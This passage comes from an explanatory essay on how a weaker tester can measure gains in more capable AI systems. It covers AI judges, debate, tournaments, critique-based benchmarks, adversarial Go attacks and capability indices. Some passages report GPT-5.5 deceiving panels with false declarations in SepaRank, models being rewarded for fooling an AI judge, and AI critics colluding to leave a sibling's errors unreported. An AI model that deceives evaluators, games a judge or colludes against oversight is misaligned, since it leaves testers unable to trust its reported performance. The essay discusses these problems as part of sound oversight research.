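Passing such checks therefore proves little. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question is useless, yet it obeys the rules about opposites, rewording and Bayes. A system can also improve on one check without becoming more consistent overall. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, its rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposites, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on rewording and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. The last rise could be due to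 chance, since it was measured on only 51 sets of questions. If the engineer's new version has fewer conflicts than the old one, she should check whether it also has fewer on rules that its developers didn't know she would use.

### What disagreement between people reveals

Some judgment tasks require choosing a label, such as which of ten legal risks a contract clause carries. Testers often have several people label each item and use the majority label as the key. A system better than those people then loses marks whenever it is right and the majority is wrong. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) partly address this problem by using how often the people labelling disagree with one another.

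People who are usually right must usually agree, since the truth is the same for all of them. If they often disagree, they can't all be very accurate. For K annotators, average accuracy can't be higher than

$$U=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(\ell_i=\ell_j)}$$

where ℓᵢ is the label that annotator i gives. The sum covers every pair, including each annotator paired with themselves, which counts as 100% agreement.

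To see why the limit holds, let f be the share of annotators who are right about an item, and draw two of them at random, allowing the same person twice. Both are right, and so agree, with probability f². Average agreement is therefore at least the average of f², which is never less than the square of the average f. Xu and colleagues derive the limit by assuming that annotators tend to be right about the same items, but this proof doesn't need that assumption.

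Setting a lower limit on the system's accuracy requires assuming that, when the majority is wrong, the system is at least as likely to give the right label as to repeat the majority's mistake. Under this assumption, its accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the majority. If that rate exceeds U, the system is more accurate than the average annotator.

Suppose five lawyers label 2,000 contract clauses, and any two of them agree on 60%. Including the self-pairs, average agreement is 68%, so U is 82.5%. The system agrees with the majority on 88% of the clauses. After allowing for luck in the choice of clauses, the formula of Xu and colleagues gives at least 98% confidence that the system beats the average lawyer. With 1,000 clauses, it would give only 82%. The engineer could do this calculation without understanding the contracts. Xu and colleagues applied the formula to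 two language tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and concluded that several models were probably already better than the average annotator.

The certificate can be false if the system has learned the annotators' mistakes, which is a real risk if it trained on what people wrote. In a changed version of the example, the lawyers share a misconception about a fifth of the clauses. Each gives the same wrong label to 80% of those clauses and the right label to the rest. On the remaining four fifths, each lawyer is right 92% of the time, so the average lawyer is right on 77.6% of all clauses. A system that always repeats the misconception and is right on 95% of the other clauses has an accuracy of 76%. It agrees with the majority on about 94% of all clauses, which is above the U of 92%, so the calculation certifies it as better than the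 average lawyer even though it is worse.

Mistakes that only the lawyers share do less harm, because they raise the lawyers' agreement and so make U harder to beat. The tester can't tell from the labels whether the system shares the lawyers' mistakes. She could look for clauses on which the system and the majority of lawyers agree but a leading specialist disagrees, though she would have to pay the specialist.

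The method also can't measure a gain once the system is much better than the annotators. If a new version corrects mistakes that the majority made, its agreement with the majority stays the same or falls.

### How much expert work an AI judge can save

The engineer could use an AI model as the judge and grade thousands of answers for almost nothing. But if the judge is less able than the system, a better version of the system may get a lower score. Suppose the judge is right about 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions and wrong about the other 16. The old version of the system answers those 84 and five others correctly, and the new version answers those 84 and ten others correctly. The judge marks wrong answers to the other 16 questions as correct, so the old version scores 84 + 11 = 95 and the new one scores 84 + 6 = 90.

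*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that such a judge ranks all systems better than itself in exactly the reverse order, if those systems are right wherever the judge is. Real models don't meet this condition perfectly. Still, in the paper's experiment, Meta's Llama 3 70B graded ten leading models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and the ranking was heavily scrambled even though the judge was right on 79% of the questions.

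The usual remedy is to have experts grade a small sample and use it to correct the judge. If the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and experts pass ten percentage points more than the judge does on a random 200, the corrected estimate is 90%. This removes the judge's bias, but the estimate is only as precise as the correction. At best, the judge's verdicts multiply the value of the expert grades by

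$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers. The judge can therefore halve the number of expert grades at most, even if it grades a million answers.

The reason is that a strong system makes few mistakes, and a judge no better than the system makes about as many. Suppose the system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge also grades 900 correctly. If the judge fails all 100 wrong answers, it must also fail 100 right ones, so only half of the answers it fails are wrong. Then ρ² is 0.44, and the 200 expert grades are worth 360. If the judge fails only 50 of the wrong answers, the expert grades are worth about 250.

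In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, using a model as a judge usually cut the number of expert grades needed by less than half, even when a strong model judged a slightly weaker one. Dorner and colleagues found larger savings when leading models judged a much weaker one. Savings could also be larger for the most capable systems if judging is much easier than doing the task. In theory, a judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the system could reduce the number of expert grades needed by up to a factor of ten. The same limit applies to human judges, including the engineer, so a thousand of her own verdicts wouldn't replace the experts either.

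A tester who corrects for AI judges' known biases, such as a preference for long answers, still needs some reliable grades from experts to tell whether she is removing a bias or a sign of quality. Long answers are sometimes better. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, correcting for length on one set of answers reduced the share of the two best answers that the method found from 58% to 52%.

### Debate before a weaker judge

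Debate is another way to make a weak judge's task easier. Two strong systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks the winner. The judge has to weigh arguments in ordinary language, without the mathematical guarantee of an interactive proof. Supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute when the two debaters are equally able.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the result depends on the ability of each side. They used 20 questions from each of four datasets. Two debaters argued over three rounds, and the judge then chose between them without seeing any source text. The researchers rated every model's skill in each role on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games for every one lost. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people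 vote for the better of two models' replies.

On questions about common misconceptions, models with greater general ability were better judges but not better debaters. Results were similar on two other datasets, and on the fourth, neither judging nor debating improved much with general ability. This is encouraging because it suggests that judges don't necessarily fall behind as debaters become more able.

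The estimate for a large gap in ability is much less encouraging. With the debaters 400 points above the judge, Engels and colleagues estimated a success rate of 51.7%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For their three other contests between a weak overseer and a strong opponent, where guessing almost never works, they estimated rates between 9.4% and 13.5%. All four rates fall further as the gap grows.

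The 51.7% is an estimate from curves fitted to the results, and the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. It also assumes a chain of oversight in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every step has to succeed. Two steps that each work 72% of the time would both work only 52% of the time. The figure therefore suggests that oversight may be unreliable across large gaps between models, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of a single debate.

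Measuring a gain takes many more questions when the judge is less accurate. Suppose the old version is right on 60% of questions and the new one on 70%. With a perfect judge, it takes about 180 questions to produce a gap of two standard errors. With a judge that is right 75% of the time, it takes about 780. With one that is right 51.7% of the time, it takes more than 170,000, even if the judge's mistakes favour neither version.

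Newer experiments give conflicting results on whether debate helps, partly because they compare it with different things. A judge that does well after a debate may have already known the answer, or may have needed to see only one objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates these effects by also testing the judge when it answers alone, sees only the proposed answer, sees that answer with a critic's opening objection, or hears from a single adviser. An engineer who wants to know whether debate helps her judge needs comparisons like these, on questions whose answers she knows and the judge doesn't.

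Longer debates may help weak judges more than strong ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used an AI judge to reward a model during training, which gives the model an incentive to fool the judge. When the judge was weakened, adding an opponent's reply made its verdicts more reliable, and letting the first speaker respond helped further. The weak judge with the longer debate led to nearly the same final accuracy as the normal judge with the shorter one. With the normal judge, the extra turn made no difference.

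Other work suggests that the weakest judges do better when advisers cooperate than when they compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered the accuracy of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. These results come from one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation is also risky for a tester because two advisers that share a mistake will have no disagreement to resolve.

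Debate can make a mistaken judge less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested AI judges that were given either a correct or a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 judges given the false belief lost 5 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the debate and 9 in another, while those given the correct belief gained 2 and 8. Debate pushed both groups further toward what they already believed. The title's claim that humans correct their judgments is good news for human testers, but a person already convinced that the system has improved should still not be the only judge.

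Even large measured gains can be hard to trust. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) had pairs of AI judges debate which of two answers was better. When a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, debated much stronger ones, measured accuracy rose by 29 to 32 percentage points. But if the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and if it couldn't read a later one, it kept the judge's previous verdict. Nobody logged how often this happened, so some of the rise may have come from these defaults. The paper presents the result as a reason to keep better records, not as evidence that debate works.

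### Grading by people who know the question

For work such as research, the best available judge may be someone who has already spent months on the same question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use such judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, but not the paper itself, then ask the researchers who wrote the paper to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings because they aren't public.

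In this experiment, agents noticed problems with their research but carried on regardless. One research question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data has drifted beyond what a prediction model can handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, additional credit for processors, and internet access.

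The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". In the second, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the corresponding human paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

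A failing score wouldn't have shown where the research went wrong. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing set-up and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, gave them up too quickly, and never started over when the results were poor. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. They would probably have scored well on a benchmark of research engineering, because it wouldn't have required them to decide when a question was settled.

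Opus 4.8's literature reviews and writing were much worse in pilot runs without extended reasoning. Even with reasoning on, the agents abandoned ideas too early. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. Sol found a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. But Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and its experiments were again too small. To judge a gain, the engineer could look for the same improvements and failures in her two versions.

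Ordinary peer review would give the tester weaker evidence. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones reviewers accept.

The evidence from the shadow evaluations is still thin. It covers two questions and five runs, counting the pilots. The original authors had far longer than six days, and no human team tried the questions under the agents' limits. The reviewers weren't neutral, and some leading members of the project are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. They published the reviews, and the logs where they could, so that others can check them.

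These results don't establish that the agents' own AI reviewers could replace the experts. The AI reviewers never accepted a draft in some fifteen rounds of revision, but they mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Both papers were poor, so the results also don't show whether these reviewers would recognise a good one.

Human grades for one year's model are also hard to compare with grades for the next year's. *EuroExec* (2026), an expert-graded test of open-ended business decisions, acknowledges that another group of experts would give different scores. Once the original experts are no longer available, adding a newer model fairly requires repeating the whole study. The engineer should therefore have the same people grade the old and new versions in the same week, without knowing which is which.

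These experts can do the work themselves, so none of them is a weaker tester, and their rejection of an answer is strong evidence against it. Their head start of several months may let them grade a system somewhat more able than they are, but not one that is far more able.

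## Having AI systems test one another

Even if the system is far more able than any expert the engineer can hire, other AI systems may be near its level. They could write questions for it, look for errors in its answers, or play games against it. Such tests get harder as the systems improve, so people don't have to keep writing harder items, but the tests only measure the systems relative to one another.

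### Ratings from wins and losses

The usual way to turn wins and losses into ratings is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each player one number, and the chance that one player beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers. On the Elo scale, the chance that A beats B is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning, and an 800-point lead means odds of a hundred to one. This is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of the test item.

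A relative test has a ceiling, even though ratings have no maximum. Suppose the new version plays 100 games against the best opponent available and wins them all. A player who wins 97% of games has about a 5% chance of winning 100 in a row, so the engineer can be 95% confident only that the true win rate is at least about 97%. That corresponds to a lead of at least about 600 rating points, but the result is consistent with a lead of 700 points or 7,000.

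| Games played, all won | Lower bound on win rate | Lower bound on lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 180 points |
| 100 | 97% | 610 points |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 1,010 points |

Playing ten times as many games raises the bound by only about 400 points. If the old version also won all its games, the match shows no gain.

Opponents of intermediate strength make it easier to estimate a large gap between two systems. If A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, then A should lead C by 800, and the engineer can estimate this without waiting for C to win one game in a hundred against A. A system that has jumped far ahead of all others has no such opponents, but she might create some by giving copies of the new version less computing time. She could then match each version against the next weaker one, from the full version down to the old one, keeping the gaps small enough that both sides win some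 games.

The size of a rating lead also depends on the game. Suppose a coin toss decides half the games and skill decides the rest. A player who always wins the games of skill wins 75% overall, a lead of 191 points, and could not extend that lead by becoming more skilled. A rating difference therefore shows which system is better at a particular game and how often it wins, but not how much more intelligent it is.

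### Disputing one step at a time

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a method that Marro and colleagues propose, turns question-answering into a game with a winner, which most intellectual work lacks. One model acts as the benchmarker and another as the answerer.

1. The benchmarker writes a question and answers it.
2. The other models look for faults in both. If one of them shows that the question is ambiguous or the benchmarker's own answer is wrong, the question drops out. This "feasibility gate" is meant to stop a model from winning with nonsense or with problems it can't solve.
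3. The answerer attempts the question. If it gives up, the benchmarker wins.
4. The benchmarker either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or makes a specific objection. The objection needs a witness, which is evidence that a judge can check by reading a short excerpt, such as a counterexample or a step that doesn't follow. The benchmarker can also object that the answer leaves out too much to check.
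5. The two models can debate the objection before a panel of other models rules on it. If the panel isn't unanimous, a person decides whether the objection holds.

An answer therefore counts as correct if nobody shows that it is wrong. The chance that answerer b wins on question i by author a is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_b-\alpha_a-\delta_{a,i})}}$$

where β is the answerer's strength, α is the benchmarker's strength, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's others. When an answer goes unchallenged, the question may have been easy or the benchmarker may have missed an error, and the outcome doesn't show which. So α combines the ability to write hard questions with the ability to spot mistakes. Marro and colleagues treat β as a measure of ability but warn against reading α that way.

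Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, tested one another using the method. Each had to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it. In every area, each of the four strongest models wrote a question that passed the gate. GPT-3.5 did so in only eight, although it had up to five attempts at each. That left 1,897 usable results. Ratings calculated from part of the data predicted 92% of the outcomes on the questions left out, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome.

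The ranking of answerers had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' rankings on three mathematics contests. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because four of the models scored above 80% on every contest and the other four scored below 30%. A ranking that placed the four stronger models first but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment is good evidence that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, but little evidence about whether it can order models of similar ability.

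### A weak judge with strong critics

Marro and colleagues also had each of the eight models replace the people who made the final rulings. With GPT-3.5 in this role, the ranking of answerers stayed the same. With GPT-4o, two neighbouring models swapped places. Marro and colleagues conclude informally on their website that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

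This claim is too strong, because the weak models did only a small part of the testing. People had ruled on 61 claims. Of these, 44 were objections to answers, about 2% of the usable results, and the other 17 concerned the questions or the benchmarkers' own answers. The panels, which included strong models, had already settled everything else. A poor judge of so few claims could have done little to change the ranking.

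The judging was also fairly easy, since the critics were usually right. When a panel agreed on a ruling, it upheld the critic's objection 566 times and rejected it ten times. A judge that upheld every objection would have matched 98% of those rulings without understanding any mathematics, but it would also have accepted any errors a critic invented.

The engineer's system may be well ahead of all the available critics, so she needs to know what weak critics can find. The evidence on this is mixed. Marro and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to check the work of the eight models. It judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers correct but agreed with 95% of its critiques. However, the 95% appears to count only the errors GPT-3.5 claimed to find, not those it missed.

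The critics missed some wrong answers. GPT-5.4 compared answers that no critic had refuted. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 both had such answers on 62 questions, and on nine of these the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one of them must have been wrong. Contradictions between the four strongest models were rare, at 0.4% or less, probably because these models made fewer errors. They could also have made the same errors, which this comparison wouldn't reveal.

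The method still reduces expert work. The whole experiment needed about 90 hours of human labelling and $3,300 of model use. The experiment doesn't show that a weak tester can do without strong critics.

### Questions from weaker models

*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) avoids critics and judges by allowing only questions that a computer can mark. In the experiments, models write short programs, and every model tries to predict each program's output, including the one that wrote it. Running the program gives the correct answer.

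A weak model can set questions that are too hard for it to answer, because it can write a program without knowing what the program will output. For example, it could write a program that starts with 7 and then, forty times over, multiplies by 3, adds 5 and keeps the last two digits. Writing this takes no more ability than writing a version with four repetitions, but predicting the result takes many more correct steps.

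A game lasts 50 rounds, and a model can't ask a question that is too similar to one it asked earlier. The model that writes a question also supplies nine wrong answers, and the other models have to pick the right answer from a list of four. Because models are sensitive to the choice and order of the options, each model answers repeatedly with different lists until the standard error of its success rate is at most five percentage points. Gould and colleagues then rate the models with TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

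The experiment most relevant to a weaker tester used questions written by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5. Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4, answered the questions but wrote none. The questions clearly distinguished between the two Sonnets, and the overall ranking hardly changed when the Sonnets later added questions. This is better evidence than the experiment with weak judges because no strong model helped write or grade the test.

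The test covers only one narrow skill, though, and a system that can run code gets every question right. The questions were also still hard enough to measure the two stronger models. If a system could predict the output of every program the weaker models wrote, their questions could not measure how much stronger it was, just as losing all 100 games to an opponent doesn't show how much better the opponent is.

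Gould and colleagues also report that models can write questions that favour their own strengths. They removed questions that the model that wrote them couldn't reliably answer. Of the five models with questions left, four did better, relative to the other models, on their own questions than on any other model's. But the filter alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose two systems each answer a random 60% of all questions correctly. If a tester keeps only the questions that the system that wrote them got right, that system scores 100% on its own questions and the other scores 60%, although the two are equally able. Marro and colleagues reduce this problem by not letting models earn points on their own questions.

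A model that writes a test for its rival can also exploit private knowledge. It could multiply two large primes and ask the rival to factor the product. The test writer would win because it already knew the primes, which wouldn't show that it was more able.

SepaRank, which Jerry Han and colleagues at Princeton published in 2026, discourages such questions by rewarding authors for dividing a panel. All members of the panel get the same yes-or-no question, and each states a probability that the answer is yes. With m members, the author's reward is

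$$\frac{4}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

where p with a bar is the average of the stated probabilities. If nobody on the panel can work out the answer, the sensible response is 50%, and if everyone gives it, the reward is zero. The reward is also zero if everyone is certain of the same answer. If three out of five are certain of yes and two are certain of no, it is 0.96. Panel members receive Brier scores, so a confident guess costs them if it is wrong.

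In a tournament of 11 models, GPT-5.5 came first, but partly through deception. In one version of the game, the model that writes a program also declares its answer, which counts even if the program outputs something else. GPT-5.5 made a false declaration 41% of the time, and panels split over whether to believe it. Claude Opus 4.8 was third best at answering but only fifth overall. It put helpful comments in 92% of its programs, so the panels tended to agree on the answer. An engineer who wants to measure problem-solving should therefore use only the answering scores and have a computer determine the correct answers.

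Question writers in SepaRank can also see and copy successful questions. In the version with questions in ordinary language, duplicates rose from 3% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five, so more rounds don't guarantee many new questions.

### When the examiner changes too

An examiner has to improve to keep up with a system that is improving. According to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Cambridge and other institutions, applies this idea to agents that revise their own code. The system improves both the agents and the AI evaluators that score them.

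This makes scores from different times hard to compare. If an agent's score rises after its evaluator has changed, the agent may have improved or the evaluator may have become more lenient. Iacob and colleagues deal with this by dividing the search into periods called epochs and keeping the evaluator fixed within each one. At the end of an epoch, the system compares new evaluators with the current one on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known labels. For an evaluator of scientific papers, the labels are past decisions to accept or reject. If a new evaluator does better on the anchor, it replaces the current one, and the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

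The anchor makes evaluators comparable over time, but not necessarily the agents they score. Coding agents have their own anchor, because the same automatic tests can check their programs in every epoch. Paper-writing agents have no anchor, so Iacob and colleagues choose the best writer within each epoch and afterwards compare the chosen writers using the same outside reviewers.

The table shows how much the choice of reviewer matters. All the reviewers are AI systems. One writer comes from a search with a fixed evaluator, and the other from a Red Queen search of about the same cost.

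| Reviewer | Accepts from fixed-evaluator writer | Accepts from Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's reviewer | 1% | 2% |
| Reviewer from an earlier self-improving system | 12% | 43% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 81% |
| Red Queen reviewer | 10% | 29% |

Every reviewer accepted more papers from the Red Queen writer, although the difference for Sakana's reviewer is too small to mean much. But if the third reviewer scored only the first writer and the fourth scored only the second, acceptance would fall from 64% to 29%, and the writing might seem to have got worse. As with human graders, each examiner should score both versions.

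An examiner that developed alongside a system may also favour it. In a test of Olympiad-style proofs, the best Red Queen prover scored 4.33 out of 7 and a human-designed prover scored 4.07. Without the Red Queen grader on the panel, the Red Queen prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08. Both gaps are well within the margin of error, but the Red Queen prover led only when that grader was included. An outside examiner would be safer for certifying a gain.

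The anchor is also limited by the people who labelled it. If a system's work becomes much better than anything in the anchor, success on the anchor no longer shows that the evaluator can judge that work. Iacob and colleagues try to overcome this limit by adding adversarial examples. They found that one reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones, so they rewarded later reviewers for rejecting AI papers that earlier ones had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both AI and human papers. However, no human reviewer read the AI papers, so the similar rates don't show that its decisions were right.

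An AI system's Elo rating can change even if the system stays the same. The Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between ratings, so somebody has to choose the zero point. Marro and colleagues set the average answerer's rating to zero. If eight systems average zero and a ninth joins at 900 points, the average rises to 100, and resetting it to zero takes 100 points off every older system. The engineer can avoid this by keeping frozen copies of a few old systems, giving them fixed ratings, and including them in every tournament. Eventually these copies will lose every game against the newest systems, and she will need stronger reference systems whose ratings she has linked to those of the old copies.

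### Shared blind spots and collusion

A group of AI systems can miss an error that a person would notice, because developers train many of them on similar text using similar methods. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that all the models in their game could share a weakness that none of them writes a question about. The game would then rank the models without revealing the weakness.

Adding critics helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. Suppose each of three critics misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of errors get past all three. But if half of each critic's misses are errors that none of them can catch, about 10% get past all three, and adding a hundred similar critics would hardly improve this. The engineer would do better to add a different kind of check, such as a proof checker, a laboratory test or a person who knows the subject.

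Collusion between the AI critics and the system under test would be hard to notice. If the critics are copies of that system, they could leave its mistakes unreported, and the tester would see only answers that appeared to have survived criticism. Rewarding critics for finding errors discourages this, but only if the rewards influence what they do. Critics from rival developers have less reason to collude, although they may still miss the same errors.

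The engineer can test a critic by planting errors. She could take 100 answers she knows to be correct, introduce one mistake into each, and label half as the work of the critic's sibling and half as a rival's. If the critic finds 45 of the 50 errors in the answers labelled as the rival's but only 30 of the 50 in those labelled as the sibling's, she shouldn't rely on it to examine the sibling. Good results on both would be less conclusive, because the critic might recognise planted errors and report those while ignoring others. The planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones a very able system makes.

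### How poor Go players beat KataGo

Ratings can also hide a fault that a much weaker opponent can exploit. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs specifically to beat it. These adversaries didn't play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders.

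A 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, so a rating based only on these games would make a poor Go player look far superior to KataGo. The Bradley-Terry model can't describe these results, because it assumes that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones. The adversaries beat KataGo, which beats the best humans, but they wouldn't necessarily beat those humans themselves. The engineer's chain of intermediate opponents has the same problem, because it relies on adding up rating differences.

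The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Wang and colleagues also found it simple enough that human experts could learn it and then consistently beat the programs without a computer's help. Ordinary games between strong programs evidently hadn't exposed the weakness, perhaps because strong players don't normally make the moves that trigger it.

The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different neural-network design. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old "cyclic" attack.

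These results show that KataGo can't be relied on against every opponent, even if it plays at a superhuman level against normal ones. A weaker tester can therefore find flaws that a rating doesn't show, provided she can try many unusual attacks on the same version of the system.

If the engineer finds such a fault in the old version, she should give a fresh attacker the same maximum number of attempts against each version. Repeating the original attack on the new version isn't enough, because its developer may have fixed only that case. If the attacker beats the old version after 1,000 attempts and the new one after 50,000, that is some evidence that the new version is more robust, though she should repeat the search several times because one attacker may have been lucky. If the attacker never beats the new version, she has learned only that this attacker couldn't do it within that limit.

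## Judging how broad and how fast the gain is

By now the engineer may have timings, exam scores, expert grades and a tournament rating for both versions of her system. These results are in different units, so she can't average them directly. The two versions may not have taken the same tests, because tests that suited the old version are too easy for the new one. To say how broad the gain is and how fast the system is improving, she needs a way to put the results on one scale.

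### One scale for different tests

Epoch AI publishes the best-known attempt, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It is a composite index, meaning one score per system estimated from many benchmarks. The study behind it, as Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, describes it, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. The method is item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

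$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here C is the ability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so Epoch AI chooses both for convenience.

A system doesn't have to take every test. Suppose every slope is 1 and the old version scores 27% on benchmark Y, which puts it one unit below Y's difficulty. A rival system scores 73% on Y and 27% on a harder benchmark, Z, so it is one unit above Y and one below Z. The new version has taken only Z and scores 73%, so it is one unit above Z. That puts the new version four units above the old one, though they have no test in common. The engineer can check this by running the old version on Z, where it should score about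 5%. If it scores 20%, the gap is closer to 2.4 units.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, which Anthropic combines with Epoch AI's public data. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

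Anthropic estimates a change in the rate of progress by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after it, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. If scores rose by 10 points a year before the date and by 19 a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. The scale's arbitrary zero and unit don't affect this ratio. But using the ratio means treating 10 points at the top of the scale as the same amount of progress as 10 points at the bottom, and they may not be equally hard to achieve or equally useful.

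The choice of date matters too, because someone who looks at the graph first and puts the bend where the line seems to steepen will tend to exaggerate the change. Epoch AI used a safer method to look for acceleration across the whole field. It fitted several curves, including a straight line, to each of four measures and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the measures, including ECI, had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. So a trend can bend because developers have found a new kind of model, even if no AI helped them.

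### One ability or several

The formula gives each system a single number for ability, so if a system has improved at only some of the tests, its score depends on their mix. If a revision adds two units to coding ability only, the score rises by about one unit when coding has half the weight and by about 1.6 when it has 80%.

This may be why Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's have sometimes seemed to disagree. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on progress in difficult mathematics. On Anthropic's index, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months, but outsiders believed it was on trend on Epoch AI's. A reader of Todd objected that both claims used the same data from Anthropic. If so, neither claim can confirm or refute the other, because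 both analyze the same measurement.

How much the mix matters depends on how closely abilities correlate in real systems. Zhu studied this with a 6 July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that puts models through the same tests in the same harness. The main analysis covered 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks, where a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or jobs that take many steps with tools. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

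Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. One component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores.

Zhu then ran two tests of whether the economic benchmarks measure something extra, with the hypotheses and thresholds fixed in advance. The structural test used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations. After removing the part of each score that the model's release date predicted, Zhu found that the four economic benchmarks didn't share a factor of their own.

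In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either a single general factor or three factors. With each benchmark's scores scaled to a variance of 1, using three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), a small but fairly clear improvement. Three factors did better with linear prediction methods, which worked best, but the single factor did better with methods based on decision trees.

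The two results can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Suppose systems differ a little in coding ability as well as in general ability, and some economic and some academic benchmarks involve coding. The economic benchmarks then share nothing that sets them apart from the academic ones, so the structural test finds no separate group. But knowing which systems code well still helps predict scores on any benchmark that involves coding. Zhu's data fit this explanation, because three factors also gave better predictions for the eight other benchmarks.

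The evidence for several abilities is still modest. All of Zhu's rules for counting factors gave one, so the three-factor version was exploratory, although two, four or five factors also predicted better than one. Predictions for the hidden benchmark also drew on the other three economic benchmarks. Earlier studies that Zhu reviews found anywhere from one to eight factors, partly because they used different rules for when to stop counting.

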